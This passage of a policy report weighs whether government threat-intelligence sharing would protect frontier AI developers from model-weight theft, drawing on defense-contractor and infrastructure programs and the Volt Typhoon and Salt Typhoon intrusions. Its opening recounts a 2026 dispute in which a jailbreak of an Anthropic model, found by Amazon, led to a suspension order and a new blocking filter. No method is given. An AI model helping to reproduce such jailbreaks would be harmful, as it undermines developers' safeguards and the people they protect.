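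Anthropic disputes most of this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company said it had seen the jailbreak used to find a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue, and that the company said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release.

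The government restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and agencies on June 26, and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 came back the next day with a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to its most capable models, tell it about significant jailbreaks and send it threat reports before publishing them. None of the commitments Anthropic listed requires the government to warn it about spies.

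The dispute concerned misuse of a model, not theft of its weights, and the government learned of the finding through Amazon, not from anything Anthropic had shared. The episode therefore doesn't show that agencies use confidential reports against the companies that send them. But within about a day, a security finding had led to an order that shut down a product, and a company lawyer could easily conclude that officials should hear as little as possible about weaknesses.

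The suspicion about China is more directly relevant. Anthropic says officials never raised Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak and the controls. If both Anthropic and Albergotti's source are right, the government acted partly on the kind of information a warning system is meant to pass on, without discussing it with the company at the time. But Axios reports that officials had raised a related case with the company a couple of weeks earlier, when they threatened export controls because a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. The source close to Anthropic said the company had revoked the access without needing the threat.

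### Privacy and the 2015 sharing act

Civil-liberties groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, had raised the fear of surveillance a decade earlier, when they opposed the bill that became the 2015 sharing act. The act protects companies from some lawsuits when they exchange threat information. The groups objected that a company had to remove personal information only if it knew, when sharing, that the information was personal and not directly related to a threat. Whatever reached the Department of Homeland Security would pass automatically to other agencies, including the military. The government could then use it to investigate some crimes that involved no hacking, without the warrant it might otherwise have needed. Wyden, the only member of the Senate Intelligence Committee to vote against the bill, called a sharing law without adequate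 privacy protections "a surveillance bill by another name".

These objections are weaker against warnings about weight theft than against some other kinds of sharing. A malicious domain or malware fingerprint usually reveals nothing about a customer, and a developer doesn't have to hand over anyone's data to receive a warning from the FBI.

Reports about misuse of a model raise a greater privacy problem, because the evidence is often what a user typed. AI developers hold enormous numbers of private conversations. Anthropic, for instance, keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. A single channel for both spy warnings and misuse reports, which some developers have proposed, would have the same privacy problem. Limiting the channel to theft would avoid most of it, but agencies would then learn less about how foreign actors use the models.

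### Keeping sharing apart from regulation

Supporters of sharing can answer the fear of leverage by proposing to separate the people who receive security information from the people who regulate. American aviation has done this since 1976. Pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before the regulator sees the reports, and the regulator generally agrees not to punish them based on those reports. The 2015 sharing act similarly restricts the use of shared threat information in regulatory enforcement.

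Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, concludes from June that government and AI companies need "more bridges — not higher walls", whereas a cautious company might decide to share less. She describes the government's use of its powers as seemingly punitive and arbitrary, and thinks trust is running low. But she blames the improvised response partly on obstacles to sharing information and the lack of a shared factual basis. If officials and Anthropic had already agreed on how to judge a jailbreak, they might have settled the matter without an order, though they were getting on so badly that they might have clashed anyway.

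Separation would probably protect companies from routine enforcement. It wouldn't have stopped the June order, which rested on export control powers and on information from another company. Legal limits on one office don't bind a cabinet secretary who gets the same information another way. But refusing to share wouldn't have protected Anthropic either. The government's leverage comes mostly from its other powers, and a narrow channel for warnings adds little to that leverage as long as the company can leave without penalty. The danger grows if the government uses warnings to reward good relations, or requires a company to open its models and user data to get them.

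### Where the views part

Almost everyone in this debate agrees that developers should harden their systems and that some states want the weights. Their disagreements come down to four questions:

1. Has sharing cut intrusions anywhere else? Defense contractors and infrastructure companies have received government intelligence for years. If they suffered fewer or shorter break-ins because of it, SolarWinds looks more like an exception. If nobody can find an effect, developers have less reason to pay for a new channel.
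2. Do warnings fit weight theft? A months-long attempt to recruit an engineer gives an agency time to notice and call. A quick copy through an unknown flaw may not.
3. Does the intelligence reach people who can act? Even an accurate warning is useless if secrecy rules keep it from the engineer who could cut off the transfer.
4. Will both sides share? Agencies may hold back to protect their sources or their own operations, and companies may keep quiet for fear of lawsuits, lost customers or another order like the one in June.

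## What sharing did for defense contractors

Defense contractors are the closest precedent for frontier developers. They are private companies whose networks hold secrets that foreign states want, and the US government has been sending them threat intelligence since about 2008. If this sharing had made theft much rarer, it would be fairly easy to argue for doing the same for AI developers.

Defense contractors are an imperfect comparison for frontier AI developers. The government is the contractors' customer, so it can write security and reporting duties into their contracts, while frontier developers earn most of their money elsewhere. Hundreds of suppliers may also hold parts of a weapon's design, so a thief who fails at the main contractor can try a small firm that makes one component. Model weights are stored in fewer places, so a developer has less to guard than the defense industry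 does, but a single theft can be enough to obtain the whole model.

### How the Defense Industrial Base program works

The Defense Department's main sharing channel is the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Program, which its Cyber Crime Center (DC3) runs day to day. Companies that handle sensitive but unclassified military information for a defense contract can join, as can their subsidiaries, their suppliers and the outside firms that manage their networks. Before 2024 the program admitted only companies cleared for classified work. A new member agrees to use the intelligence only for defensive purposes and to keep it inside the program. It also buys a certificate for encrypted email, which costs a few hundred dollars, according to the program's director, Terry Kalka (Host, 2026, *DC3 Seeks New Contractors for DCISE Voluntary Cyber Information-Sharing Program*).

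Kalka's *Securing the Defense Ecosystem* reports more than 1,300 member companies. The NSA (2024) counts more than 100,000 companies in the defense industry, so roughly one in a hundred is a member.

Members receive reports on attackers, along with indicators to load into their security software. According to DC3, they also get classified information that agencies have downgraded for release. DC3's *2025 Annual Report* counts 1,296 threat reports and 170,503 indicators for the year. That is about 467 indicators a day, far too many for people to check by hand. Yet DC3 was still developing a platform to deliver them automatically, and in the meantime it uses encrypted email and, in an emergency, the telephone. Kalka says that 95 percent of the data isn't commercially available. That may well be true, but an address that appears on no other list can still be one the attacker has already abandoned.

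DC3 helps some members more directly. It analyzes logs from more than 350 contractor firewalls and automatically blocks about 46,000 threats a month. It also offers sensors that monitor traffic inside a company's network, and it examines malware that members send in. In 2025 its analysts held 26 sessions with individual members, reaching at most 2 percent of the membership.

Members can choose whether to tell DC3 about suspicious activity, but most defense contracts require a company, member or not, to report an actual incident that affects protected information, the systems that hold it or the company's ability to do critical work. The company must file a first report within 72 hours of discovering the incident and keep the affected disks, or copies of them, for 90 days in case the department asks for them. Within two hours of receiving a report, DC3 posts it on a classified site for other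 agencies. It also sends a copy to the officials who manage any contract that may be affected. Its analysts then use what they learn to warn other contractors, without naming the victim unless the victim agrees.

The 72 hours start when the company notices the intruder. If that takes ten months, other contractors get their warning ten months late.

### The 2011 pilot

In May 2011 the Defense Department began testing a more ambitious form of sharing. The NSA gave the contractors' internet providers classified signatures, which are patterns that identify particular pieces of malicious code. Giving them to dozens of company security teams would have risked showing foreign states which of their tools the NSA had found. The providers checked incoming email against the signatures, quarantined anything that matched, and redirected traffic bound for known malicious sites, so the government didn't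 have to monitor the contractors' networks itself.

In August, about halfway through the pilot's planned 90 days, Deputy Defense Secretary William Lynn said it had revealed hundreds of signatures "we wouldn't previously have seen" and had stopped hundreds of attempted intrusions, according to Miles in *Sharing intelligence helps contractors strengthen cyber defenses*. Lynn also announced that the government would extend the pilot to more contractors and some critical infrastructure, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

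A study that the department commissioned from Carnegie Mellon University was less favorable. The researchers found that the providers could be trusted with NSA data and that the idea of sharing this way worked. But the early signatures were "stale when deployed", and in many cases they blocked only what the companies could have blocked themselves, according to the Benton Institute's *Cyber defense effort is mixed, study finds*, which summarizes a Washington Post story. ExecutiveGov, citing the Post, reports that the pilot detected 52 cases of malicious activity at 17 companies, only two of them through NSA data that the companies didn't already have.

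Two in 52 is a poor result, but the figure has limits. The Pentagon gave the study to Congress but didn't publish it, so the count relies on the Post's account. It is also hard to reconcile with Lynn's hundreds of stopped intrusions, unless Lynn was counting every blocked message and the researchers were counting separate cases. Some of the data the companies "already had" may have come from the government through the older sharing program. The count also doesn't show whether either of the two extra catches prevented a serious theft.

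In 2012, according to Defense Daily, the head of US Cyber Command acknowledged early shortcomings in how the pilot shared data, but said the government had since applied the lessons and contractors had benefited. The Department of Homeland Security then took over as lead.

The companies in the pilot included Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Raytheon, which had some of the best security teams in American industry. The researchers thought companies with less mature defenses would gain more. Frontier developers are much more like Lockheed than a small parts supplier, since they can hire good people and buy commercial threat intelligence. The pilot therefore suggests that a feed of secret signatures would add little for them, even if it helped the smaller firms they depend on.

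### The NSA's free services

The NSA now does much of its work with contractors through its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which offers services at no charge to any company with a defense contract or access to non-public defense information. NSA's *DIB Cybersecurity Services* describes four of them:

- A filter for malicious domains. Before a computer connects to a website, it looks up the site's numerical address. The filter refuses the lookup if the site is on a list of known threats, to which the NSA adds its own indicators.
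- Scanning of the company's internet-facing systems, with a list of weaknesses in order of urgency.
- Threat intelligence written for defense contractors, sent over a secure channel through which the company's analysts can ask questions.
- Automated penetration testing, in which software attacks the company's internal network to find out how far a real intruder could get.

The center served more than 600 companies in 2023, according to the NSA (2023), and 1,000 by the end of fiscal 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *1000 DoD Contractors Now Covered by NSA's Free Cyber Services Program* (2025) gives the same number for August 2025. Most of these companies are small businesses, but the NSA's Bailey Bickley said at an event that month that today's contractors include AI companies whose models the military is adopting. A frontier developer with a defense contract could therefore probably enroll now.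 Enrolling doesn't require a company to report incidents to the center, although its contracts may still require it to report them to the Defense Department.

The domain filter has the most impressive figures. The NSA's 2023 review credits it with 10 billion blocks since it began, but NSA's *Cybersecurity Services*, a fact sheet from November 2024, gives 4 billion. A running total shouldn't fall, so the agency must have changed what it counts. The 2023 review describes the 10 billion as "blocks" on one page and as domains "processed and/or blocked" on another. The share of blocks that came from the NSA's own indicators varies even more.

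| Group and date | Total blocks | Blocks from NSA indicators | Share from the NSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users of the filter, 2023 review | 10 billion | 20 million | 0.2% |
| All users of the filter, November 2024 | 4 billion | More than 140 million | About 3.5% |
| Just over 20 suppliers to US European Command, fiscal 2024 | More than 3.4 million | 3.2 million | About 94% |

The first two rows don't show an improvement, because the totals changed. The last row might mean that the NSA knew a great deal about the attackers targeting those suppliers, or that a few computers kept trying to reach the same few domains.

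### What a blocked connection counts

A blocked connection is one attempt by one computer to reach one address. Malware that can't reach its controllers usually keeps trying, so a single infected laptop can produce thousands of blocks in a day. Much of the total is likely ordinary crime, such as fake login pages and botnets (networks of hijacked computers), which a commercial filter would also catch. Some blocks are signs of failure, because malware trying to reach its controllers has already infected a computer.

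Blocking a domain also doesn't end an operation, since attackers can easily switch to another. The NSA wrote in 2023 that the activity its indicators blocked would "have otherwise gone undetected and unmitigated", but it could be sure of that only if it knew what the companies' other defenses would have caught.

The agency's older claim for the filter has a similar weakness. In 2020 Anne Neuberger, then its cybersecurity director, cited an internal analysis that secure lookups could hinder 92 percent of malware attacks, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Pilot Providing Secure DNS Services to DIB*. That figure is an estimate of how much malware depends on domain lookups, not a count of attacks the filter stopped. A state can also evade the filter by using a method from the other 8 percent.

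DC3's estimate of money saved is no better. Kalka says a program in which outside researchers look for flaws in contractors' systems saved about $1.3 billion in 2025. That figure comes from multiplying the 128 flaws that companies fixed by $10.22 million, the average cost of a data breach. It assumes that each flaw would otherwise have led to a separate breach of average cost, which is very unlikely.

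### Warnings that companies acted on

The evidence about specific warnings is better. When the NSA learns that a state has begun exploiting a known software flaw, it checks which of its enrolled companies have the vulnerable product and tells them. By its 2023 review, it had sent more than 550 of these notices, and companies had responded to 80 percent of them. A response doesn't always mean the company fixed the flaw, but this is some of the only evidence that companies act on warnings about their own systems, which supporters of sharing intelligence with AI developers mostly assume.

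In fiscal 2024 the NSA found known flaws in the systems of several companies that carry cargo and troops for the military, and saw attackers trying to exploit them. It alerted the companies, which patched the flaws within hours and confirmed that nobody had broken in. In another case, tips from industry led the NSA to hackers probing contractors' networks, and it notified the targets before any detectable compromise. It also passed on a security company's intelligence about an attempt to manipulate contractors' employees. That attempt is closer to the recruitment that worries AI developers.

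These cases are the closest the public record comes to showing that a warning prevented a theft, but they are limited evidence. The NSA chose the examples and didn't name the companies, and the transport companies could have closed the same holes by patching promptly. Bickley said Chinese hackers still prefer to break in through publicly known flaws that companies haven't fixed. Much of the NSA's work for small contractors is therefore reminding them to do basic maintenance, which a frontier developer should need less.

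The penetration tests showed that these companies still had a lot of basic security work to do. Across 200 contractors, the software found 50,000 weaknesses, and the companies fixed more than 70 percent of them. At one research firm, the test reached over three million files in five minutes, including some about nuclear-powered submarines and aircraft carriers. The median time to take control of a company's whole network was 13 minutes, which is too short for a warning to help.

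### Thefts that continued

Foreign states kept stealing from contractors while the sharing programs grew. The F-35 fighter is the best-known target. In 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that intruders had copied several terabytes of data about its design and electronics. Those intrusions went back to at least 2007, and most of them are weaker evidence against a program that was only starting than later intrusions are. In 2016 a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, pleaded guilty to conspiring with hackers in China between 2008 and 2014 to steal military data from American contractors. Their targets included the F-35, the F-22 and Boeing's C-17 transport plane.

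Also in 2016, a hacker took about 30 gigabytes of data from a small Australian aerospace subcontractor, including restricted data on the F-35. The company had one person running its computers and had left default passwords in place. Australia's signals intelligence agency learned of the breach from a partner organization that November, about four months after the hacker got in. This was outside the American program, but it shows that an accurate warning to the right country can still come too late to protect the data.

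In June 2018, officials told the Washington Post that hackers working for the Chinese government had stolen 614 gigabytes of data that January and February from a contractor for the Navy's undersea warfare center in Rhode Island. The stolen data included plans for a submarine-launched supersonic anti-ship missile. The contractor had kept the data on an unclassified network, although officials said that, taken together, it could be considered classified. Nobody stopped the hackers from taking more than half a terabyte, so size alone won't protect model weights.

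The best public timeline of such an intrusion comes from a joint advisory by CISA, the FBI and the NSA, CISA's *Impacket and Exfiltration Tool Used to Steal Sensitive Information* (2022). It describes a contractor that probably several advanced hacking groups had entered:

| Date | What happened at the contractor |
|---|---|
| Mid-January 2021 | Intruders got into the email server and searched mailboxes within four hours |
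| February 2021 | They returned and collected sensitive files about contracts |
| March 2021 | They used newly public flaws in Microsoft's email software to install 17 hidden access tools |
| July to October 2021 | They took the remaining sensitive files with a custom-built tool |
| November 2021 | CISA began helping the company respond |
| Mid-January 2022 | The last known access by the intruders |

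The agencies didn't name the company, so outsiders can't tell whether it belonged to a sharing program. But public warnings were available. Microsoft released fixes for the email flaws on March 2, 2021, CISA ordered federal agencies to deal with them the next day, and the flaws were widely reported. The intruders stayed for another ten months and took the last of the files long after those warnings. A timely notice that named this company might have saved those files, but a blocklist probably wouldn't have, because the theft tool sent them to a folder on Microsoft's OneDrive, a cloud service that many companies allow.

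The record shows that regular government intelligence does not make theft rare across an industry that determined states target. It doesn't prove that sharing failed, because nobody knows how many thefts there would have been without the programs.

### Missing evaluations

On the public record, neither the Defense Department nor an outside auditor has measured whether contractors that receive government intelligence suffer fewer intrusions. DC3 counts reports and indicators, and the NSA counts blocks, companies and flaws. When the NSA launched four trial services in 2023, it promised to measure whether they worked against state hackers. The published results for one of them, automated penetration testing, are counts of weaknesses found and fixed.

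The closest thing to an evaluation of this sharing is *DOD Cybersecurity* (2022), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. It examined whether contractors' incident reports were complete and on time, and whether the Department of Defense shared them properly. It found that the department hadn't decided whether to tell everyone concerned about contractor incidents that its own cybersecurity units detected. GAO warned that the department could miss chances to spot threats as a result, and the department accepted its recommendations. The report also shows that cyber incidents fell from 3,880 in 2015 to 948 in 2021, but these were on the department's own networks, so the fall isn't evidence that sharing protected contractors.

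A proper evaluation would be difficult. Large contractors attract more attacks and may also be more willing to join, which would make members look worse than other companies. Members also get help finding intruders, so they might report more intrusions even if the actual number fell. The government has had more than fifteen years to try to avoid some of these problems by admitting similar companies in random order and having the same outside team search all of their networks.

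### From voluntary sharing to certification

While the sharing programs grew, the Defense Department became less willing to trust contractors to protect themselves. From the end of 2017, most companies with sensitive defense information had to apply 110 security requirements from the government's standards institute, but the companies vouched for their own compliance. In 2019 the department's inspector general found that contractors weren't applying the required protections consistently, and that some didn't require a second proof of identity at login.

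The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it announced in 2019 and began writing into contracts in November 2025. Companies that hold only basic contract information assess themselves against 15 requirements. Those with more sensitive information must meet all 110, and many need an outside assessor to confirm it. A smaller group, whose work is most attractive to foreign governments, must meet 24 more and pass a government assessment. A company that falls short can lose the chance to bid.

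CMMC makes hardening compulsory, which suggests that the department didn't think intelligence and voluntary effort were enough. Officials also expanded sharing, opening the Defense Industrial Base program to thousands more companies while they were finishing the certification rules. Certification and sharing support each other. One of the 110 requirements is to monitor security alerts and act on them, and the NSA advertises its threat intelligence service as a way to help meet it. An assessor can therefore ask a contractor what it did with the warnings it received, but nobody can require a company that only volunteers to answer that question.

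Frontier developers that sell to the military may also need CMMC certification, but it would not necessarily protect their model weights, because it covers the systems that handle the government's information. A developer could pass by keeping its defense work on a separate, well-protected network while storing the weights of its main models on another network that no assessor had examined.

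## What sharing did for critical infrastructure

Defense contractors get intelligence from the government, which is also their customer. Power and telephone companies and water systems mostly serve the public, which makes them more like frontier developers. The US government counts them as critical infrastructure, meaning industries whose failure would endanger the country, and it has tried several ways of sending them threat intelligence.

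Foreign states usually want something different from infrastructure companies than from AI developers. A state that breaks into a power company may hope to stay for years, so that it can cut off the electricity in a war, while someone who steals model weights can leave once they have copied them. Infrastructure companies should therefore have more time than developers to act on a warning. If warnings still reached them late, developers have reason to worry.

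The main programs send quite different things, and the public figures about them mostly count activity.

| Program | What it sends | What the public figures count |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Indicator Sharing | Unclassified indicators, from machine to machine | Indicators and participants |
| Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP) | Findings from sensors at utilities, informed by classified intelligence | Share of electricity customers covered |
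| Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, closed in 2023 | Classified indicators, through approved service providers | Indicators and companies protected |
| Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative | Advisories, joint plans and discussion during a crisis | Members and publications |
| Pre-ransomware notifications | A direct warning to one organization | Warnings sent and an estimate of money saved |

### Automated Indicator Sharing

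CISA created Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) in 2016, after Congress passed the 2015 sharing act. Participants' computers connect to CISA's server to collect and send indicators in a standard format that security software can read. Software checks each submission for personal information, a person reviews anything doubtful, and CISA hides the sender's identity before passing the indicator on. The service is free and voluntary.

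The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, reviews this sharing every two years. DHS Office of Inspector General (2020) found that CISA had met the law's basic requirements, but told it to finish upgrading the system, hire more staff and get participants to share more. The next review covered 2019 and 2020, when participation and the volume of shared information were rising, but the information was "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats", according to Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*.

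The main complaint was that the shared indicators lacked context. An indicator might be little more than an internet address. A security team can block the address, but if the same address appears in last month's logs, the team can't tell whether the traffic came from a harmless scan or a foreign intelligence service.

The inspector general's 2024 review found that the number of indicators shared fell 93 percent between 2020 and 2022, according to FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*, while the number of participants fell from 304 to 135, as The Record reported. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) extends the figures to 2024.

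| Year | Indicators and defensive measures shared | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 4.4 million | 252 |
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 304 |
| 2021 | 9.9 million | 150 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 105 |

The volume figures are a poor measure of how well AIS works. They fell sharply in 2022 because one federal agency stopped sharing indicators; it had been supplying about 9 million. They recovered in 2024 because one cybersecurity company joined. That company supplied 89 percent of the collection open to all participants and 83 percent of the collection for federal agencies. Each share comes to about 4.4 million indicators, so the total almost certainly counts the same indicators twice. Without that company, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million.

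Participants told CISA that the volume of indicators bothered them less than the difficulty of finding the ones relevant to their industry. AIS sends everyone "one all-inclusive feed", according to a joint report by several inspectors general quoted by Mondaq. A water company gets indicators from attacks on banks, and its equipment may not have room for all of them. In 2022 CISA began attaching its own opinion score to each indicator so that participants could filter out the doubtful ones.

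The inspector general asked 135 AIS participants for their views, and only ten answered, none of them federal agencies. The private participants it interviewed said AIS was useful, but organizations that had stopped looking at the feed were probably among the least likely to reply.

AIS costs about $1 million a month, or roughly $114,000 a year for each participant in 2024. The per-participant figure overstates the cost per user, because some participants are ISACs, which can pass indicators on to their members. CISA had run the program for nine years when the inspector general recommended that it weigh the costs against the benefits. CISA agreed to do so by June 30, 2026. It said it had no near-term plans to close AIS, and officials hoped to fold it into a larger platform that would also carry commercial threat feeds.

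AIS looks like the least useful of these programs for a frontier developer. The smaller firms that the developer depends on might get more out of it, as with the secret signatures in the 2011 pilot.

### Sensors at the utilities

CRISP comes closer to the joint threat hunting that IAPS wants to try with AI developers. A utility installs a device that collects data about traffic on its business network. Analysts at the Energy Department's national laboratories examine the data using government intelligence, and the utility hears about anything suspicious. E&E News reported in *Grid's 'town crier' separates cyber signal from noise* that CRISP was one of the few government-linked programs that actively scan private American networks, and that some utilities had concerns about it.

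CRISP has grown. The Department of Energy's *Energy Sector Cybersecurity Preparedness* reported that participating utilities served more than 75 percent of electricity customers in the continental United States. By December 2025 they served over 90 percent, according to Michael Ball's testimony to a House subcommittee, *Securing America's Energy Infrastructure* (Ball, 2025). Ball heads the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC), which manages CRISP.

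Counting customers makes the coverage look more complete than it is, because a few large companies serve most Americans while many towns and rural cooperatives run their own small utilities. CRISP charges fees, and participants paid most of its early budget of about $8 million, according to E&E News' *DOE seeks to offer cyberthreat-sharing defenses to small utilities*. Mark Weatherford, a former DHS cybersecurity official, said at the time that smaller utilities probably couldn't take part unless the program became affordable or the government subsidized it. The Energy Department has since spent about $3 million a year helping them join.

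CRISP also detected Volt Typhoon, one of China's most careful hacking operations, and gave its members a head start against it. Ball told Congress that CRISP began reporting on the group to members and the Energy Department in October 2022, seven months before Microsoft and government agencies named it publicly. No other program in this section has had as clear a success against state hackers.

It's hard to say how much the head start achieved. Ball was asking Congress to fund a program that his organization manages, and he didn't say how many utilities had found or removed intruders because of it. He noted that no cyberattack has yet cut off power to anyone in North America, but that doesn't show whether the head start helped, since Volt Typhoon seems to have been preparing for a future attack.

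A similar sensor could help an AI developer by spotting traffic to a server that only an intelligence agency knows is hostile. It would help less with noticing that terabytes are leaving the network, because the developer can do that itself. According to E-ISAC's *Information Sharing Guide* (2026), CRISP reports on activity in participants' information technology networks. An AI developer that put sensors only on its office network could miss a theft from the computers that run its models.

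The electricity industry can also follow up on its warnings. E-ISAC belongs to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which enforces mandatory security standards and can require utilities to report their progress in responding to some alerts. E-ISAC stays separate from the enforcement staff so that utilities can share information voluntarily without exposing it to regulators. AIS has no comparable way to follow up, and nobody knows what most of its participants do with the indicators they receive.

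### A classified feed and a planning group

Enhanced Cybersecurity Services grew out of the 2011 pilot for defense contractors. DHS gave classified indicators to approved internet and security companies, which used them to protect their customers. President Obama opened the program to every critical infrastructure sector in 2013. Only about 40 companies were taking part in May 2014, when the DHS inspector general blamed the slow growth on limited outreach and resources.

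In 2023 the program sent 2,315 classified indicators to what the inspector general called a small number of partners. CISA closed the program that December, after concluding that classified indicators were "more costly in technology and manpower than any assumed successes warranted", and shared no classified indicators in 2024.

That is a damaging verdict from the agency that ran the service, and it agrees with what Carnegie Mellon's researchers found in the original pilot. The word "assumed" also suggests that CISA didn't have a solid count of successes to weigh against it. OpenAI and Anthropic asked for classified intelligence little more than a year after the service closed. CISA's experience makes another classified feed hard to justify, but it doesn't rule out everything the companies asked for, because a secret report about a spy posing as a recruiter could be far more useful than a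 secret list of addresses.

CISA set up the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative in August 2021. It brings agencies together with companies such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and the large telephone carriers to plan for attacks and share information during them. An early test came that December, when researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, free software used in thousands of products. Members shared what they were seeing, and CISA kept a public list of affected products.

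This kind of work is more valuable than a list of addresses when a new flaw appears and nobody has complete information about it, but it's harder to evaluate. Membership figures don't show whether a member fixed a flaw sooner. Critics complained that the group had grown without a clear purpose, and in 2024 CISA's own advisory committee urged it to concentrate on operational work and set clearer rules for membership.

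After two exercises in 2024, the collaborative published a guide in January 2025 on how companies can share information about incidents involving AI systems. OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to it. The guide gives AI developers a way to report an incident to CISA, but it doesn't give CISA any new intelligence about foreign spies.

The Energy Department is building a version for its own sector, the Energy Threat Analysis Center. Its members meet in both classified and unclassified settings, and utilities explain to intelligence analysts what a report would mean for a real power grid. An analyst who has never worked at an AI developer might need similar help to recognize which of the developer's systems a foreign intelligence service is targeting.

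### Ransomware warnings

CISA's most promising results come from phoning organizations to warn them that criminals have just broken into their networks. Ransomware gangs encrypt a victim's files and demand payment to unlock them, but they usually need hours or days to spread through the network first. Outside security researchers sometimes notice the break-in during that time and tip off CISA, which finds the right person at the organization to call.

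The program began in late 2022. CISA reported more than 1,200 of these warnings in 2023 and more than 2,100 in 2024. It has reportedly estimated the damage prevented at about $9 billion. Any such estimate depends on guesses about how many of the warned organizations would otherwise have suffered an attack, how many stopped it because of the warning, and what each attack would have cost. Even if CISA had sent 5,000 warnings by then, the average would be $1.8 million per warning, so a large share of them would need to have prevented an expensive attack.

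The program would be worthwhile even if the true figure were much lower, because a phone call costs very little. CISA could also test it better than most forms of sharing, by comparing how many organizations had their files encrypted among those it reached in time and among similar ones it failed to reach.

Criminals are a much easier case than states, though. A gang attacks many organizations with the same tools and servers, so researchers learn to recognize it, while a state can build new ones for a single target. The tips come largely from private researchers, so CISA can usually pass on the details without exposing an intelligence source. A ransomware gang also has to announce itself to get paid, so people can see whether the warning worked, whereas a state that steals weights would prefer that nobody find out.

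The timing also differs. Ransomware attackers encrypt data at the end of an attack, so a victim that acts before then can prevent most of the damage. A weight thief does the damage as soon as the copy gets out.

### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is a better test of whether warnings work against a state. This Chinese group broke into American communications, energy, transportation and water companies, apparently so China could disrupt them in a crisis. It got in through routers and other network equipment, often using already public flaws, and then relied on the victims' own administration tools.

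| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early 2019 or before | The group has access to some of its victims |
| October 2022 | CRISP begins reporting on the group to its members |
| February 2023 | Intruders enter the electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts |
| May 2023 | Microsoft and government agencies publish the group's methods |
| November 2023 | The FBI tells the Littleton utility that it has intruders |
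| December 2023 | The FBI removes the group's malware from hundreds of routers |
| February 2024 | US agencies disclose that access at some victims had lasted at least five years |

Several organizations share the credit for finding the group. CRISP was reporting on it in 2022, and the New York Times reported that Microsoft and US intelligence agencies detected suspicious code in telecommunications systems in Guam and elsewhere in early 2023. But the five-year figure means that the intruders had been inside some companies for more than three years before CRISP's first report. The agencies didn't name those companies or say when each one learned of the intrusion.

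Littleton's utility serves two small towns northwest of Boston. Its general manager suspected a scam when an FBI agent phoned him on a Friday, much as the Democratic National Committee's contractor had in 2015. FBI and CISA staff arrived the following Monday. The security company Dragos, which worked with the utility, later reported that the intruders had been in the network for more than 300 days in all and had collected information about how the local grid was laid out and run. The utility removed them and redesigned its network to make that information less useful.

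The warning did a lot of good. The utility hadn't discovered the break-in itself. After the warning, it got expert help, and the intruders lost their access before they used it to cut off anyone's power. But the warning came about nine months after the break-in. If the intruders had stolen model weights instead, they could have been running the model for most of that time.

The earlier, more general warnings didn't protect Littleton. Acting on the May advisory required threat hunting, and a small utility has few people who can do that. CRISP's fees had long kept utilities of this size out of the program. A frontier developer has the staff and the money, so it would have been in a better position to act on the same advisory, though its suppliers might not have been.

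The FBI's router operation helped without requiring infrastructure companies to receive or understand a warning. With a court's permission, agents deleted malware from hundreds of routers, mostly in homes and small offices, that the hackers had been using to hide where their traffic came from. The benefit was temporary, since researchers later saw the group rebuilding its network, but the operation forced the hackers to spend time on repairs.

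Nobody knows how many victims remain undiscovered. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, told Congress in January 2024 that what her agency had found was probably only a small part of the total.

### Salt Typhoon

The companies that Salt Typhoon attacked look more like frontier developers. They were large telecommunications carriers with big security teams and decades of working with the government. Ball says analysts believe China's Ministry of State Security runs the group. Salt Typhoon had compromised nine American carriers by the end of 2024. It took records of who had called whom, listened to some calls by senior political figures, and reached systems the carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps.

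Government and industry each found part of the operation, which is how supporters of two-way sharing expect it to work. In January 2025 Easterly said that CISA's threat hunters had first seen the group on federal networks, before anyone understood the scale of the campaign. That discovery and tips from companies led investigators to servers the hackers had rented, which helped reveal what the hackers had done to the carriers.

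But it took a long time. The FBI began investigating the attacks on the carriers around mid-2024, and a White House official later estimated that the campaign had been under way for one to two years. Carriers found out at different times that year, and the public first heard about it from the Wall Street Journal in September. In early December, officials still couldn't promise that the intruders were gone.

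Sharing did help once investigators knew what to look for. CISA, the NSA and the FBI published advice on how to search for the group and secure network equipment against it. On December 27 the White House said a ninth hacked carrier had been identified after the government told companies how to hunt for the intruders. This is good evidence that intelligence about attackers' methods can help a capable company find intruders it had missed, though by then the spies may have had what they wanted.

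T-Mobile fared better and mostly credited its own defenses. It said it had noticed hackers trying to get in from another carrier's network, cut the connection and kept them from reaching customers' calls and messages. Unlike the government's warnings, these defenses worked before the intruders had established themselves in the network. T-Mobile couldn't be certain that the hackers were Salt Typhoon.

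The group often got in through equipment that its owners hadn't updated, according to Ball, and avoided detection for years. A company that learns China is interested in it still has to fix its old routers. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission declared that carriers had a legal duty to secure their networks. This was the only new obligation that might have forced all the carriers to act on what they had learned, but the commission reversed the decision that November after a change of administration.

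There won't be a full public account soon, either. A board of officials and outside experts had begun investigating Salt Typhoon when DHS dismissed its members in January 2025. Its report might have shown which warnings each carrier received, when they arrived, and what the carrier did next, which are the facts an AI developer would most want to know.

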